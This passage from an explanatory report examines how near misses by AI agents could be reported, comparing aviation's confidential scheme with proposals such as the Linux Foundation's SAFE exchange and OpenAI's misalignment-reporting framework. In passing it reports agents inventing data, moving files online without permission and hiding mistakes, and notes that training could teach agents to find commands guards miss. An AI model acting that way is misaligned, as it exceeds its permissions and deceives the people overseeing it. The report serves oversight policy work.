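Any definition also gives companies ways to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted encrypted data from the duty to report a breach. Some companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A company with a reason to hide near misses could similarly describe a deleted database as "only a copy", or turn off a guard so that there are no blocked actions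 to report.

Rewarding teams for low near-miss counts would encourage both. Similarly, training an agent to trigger fewer guards might teach it to find commands the guards don't recognise. A better measure would combine near misses with actual losses and the results of tests in which staff send dangerous commands to see whether the guards catch them.

Privacy is harder to protect for agents than for pilots. A trajectory may contain customers' data, passwords and business plans. NASA can destroy an original report because its analysts have already read the account and phoned the reporter if necessary. Destroying an agent's trajectory would make reruns impossible. Ezell and colleagues recommend that the report include redacted logs and the company keep the complete ones, which would avoid this problem. Even then, removing a developer's name may not conceal its identity if only one or two companies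 could have built the model described.

### Which AI schemes accept near misses?

The closest AI equivalent to ASRS is still a proposal. On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, then publish lessons from them. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face helped write the draft.

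Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal that would require members to report certain near misses involving agents and preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and other evidence. They would send a first confidential report within four business days and, where appropriate, publish a preliminary account within 30. An agent's belief that its surroundings were simulated would not excuse its operator from reporting, so a company could not omit a case because it accepted the agent's explanation.

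The listed incidents concern unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, breaches of confidential information, and agents that keep probing a live target after their operator suspects a problem. An agent that almost deletes its own company's database doesn't clearly fit any of these. SAFE might therefore collect near misses like those in the 2026 cyber tests but not the ones most relevant to Replit or PocketOS.

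An Nvidia executive told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's model and compared the scaffold's records to an aircraft's flight recorder. But ASRS relies on people's accounts, not flight recorders. SAFE would combine both kinds of evidence, which is better for finding causes, but it asks members to hand over more sensitive material without formal legal protection. Aviation, by contrast, is adding protections. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October order that protects certain safety information shared by industry groups.

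Participation is another weakness. Cybersecurity Dive notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance behind SAFE. NASA's voluntary, confidential reporting system for US railways has also lacked wide support. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily to AI, partly because competing developers are reluctant to share technical information and the AI industry has almost no unions to help run such programmes.

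Developers have also begun to publish some of their own findings. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour, and gave six examples from the previous six months. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that agents had invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes. The framework can cover near misses because it doesn't require the behaviour to have caused harm. Wheatley describes it as a channel for users, but *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an internal reporting process. OpenAI decides what to publish, so the six examples can't show how common each kind of failure is.

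Public databases accept a wider range of cases. The AI Incident Database's definition includes events that nearly caused harm. The OECD's common reporting framework covers hazards as well as incidents, and according to the OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents*, the standards organisations ETSI and ISO are considering building on it. But not every hazard is a near miss. For example, the OECD's monitor classified OpenAI's warning about its future models as a hazard, although no agent had done anything (*OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models*, 2025).

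Government channels focus on serious harm. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, so a blocked command would not qualify. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed that Congress set up a national system to identify risks before they cause widespread harm. Independent Australia's *AI near misses* calls for a register that would record who noticed a problem, who acted and whether the repair worked.

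Schemes run by large developers would also miss many agents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent reporting that covers open models, which people can run on their own computers. When they do, the model's developer may have no logs. A near miss would enter the record only if the scaffold's maker had built in a way to capture it or the user chose to report it.
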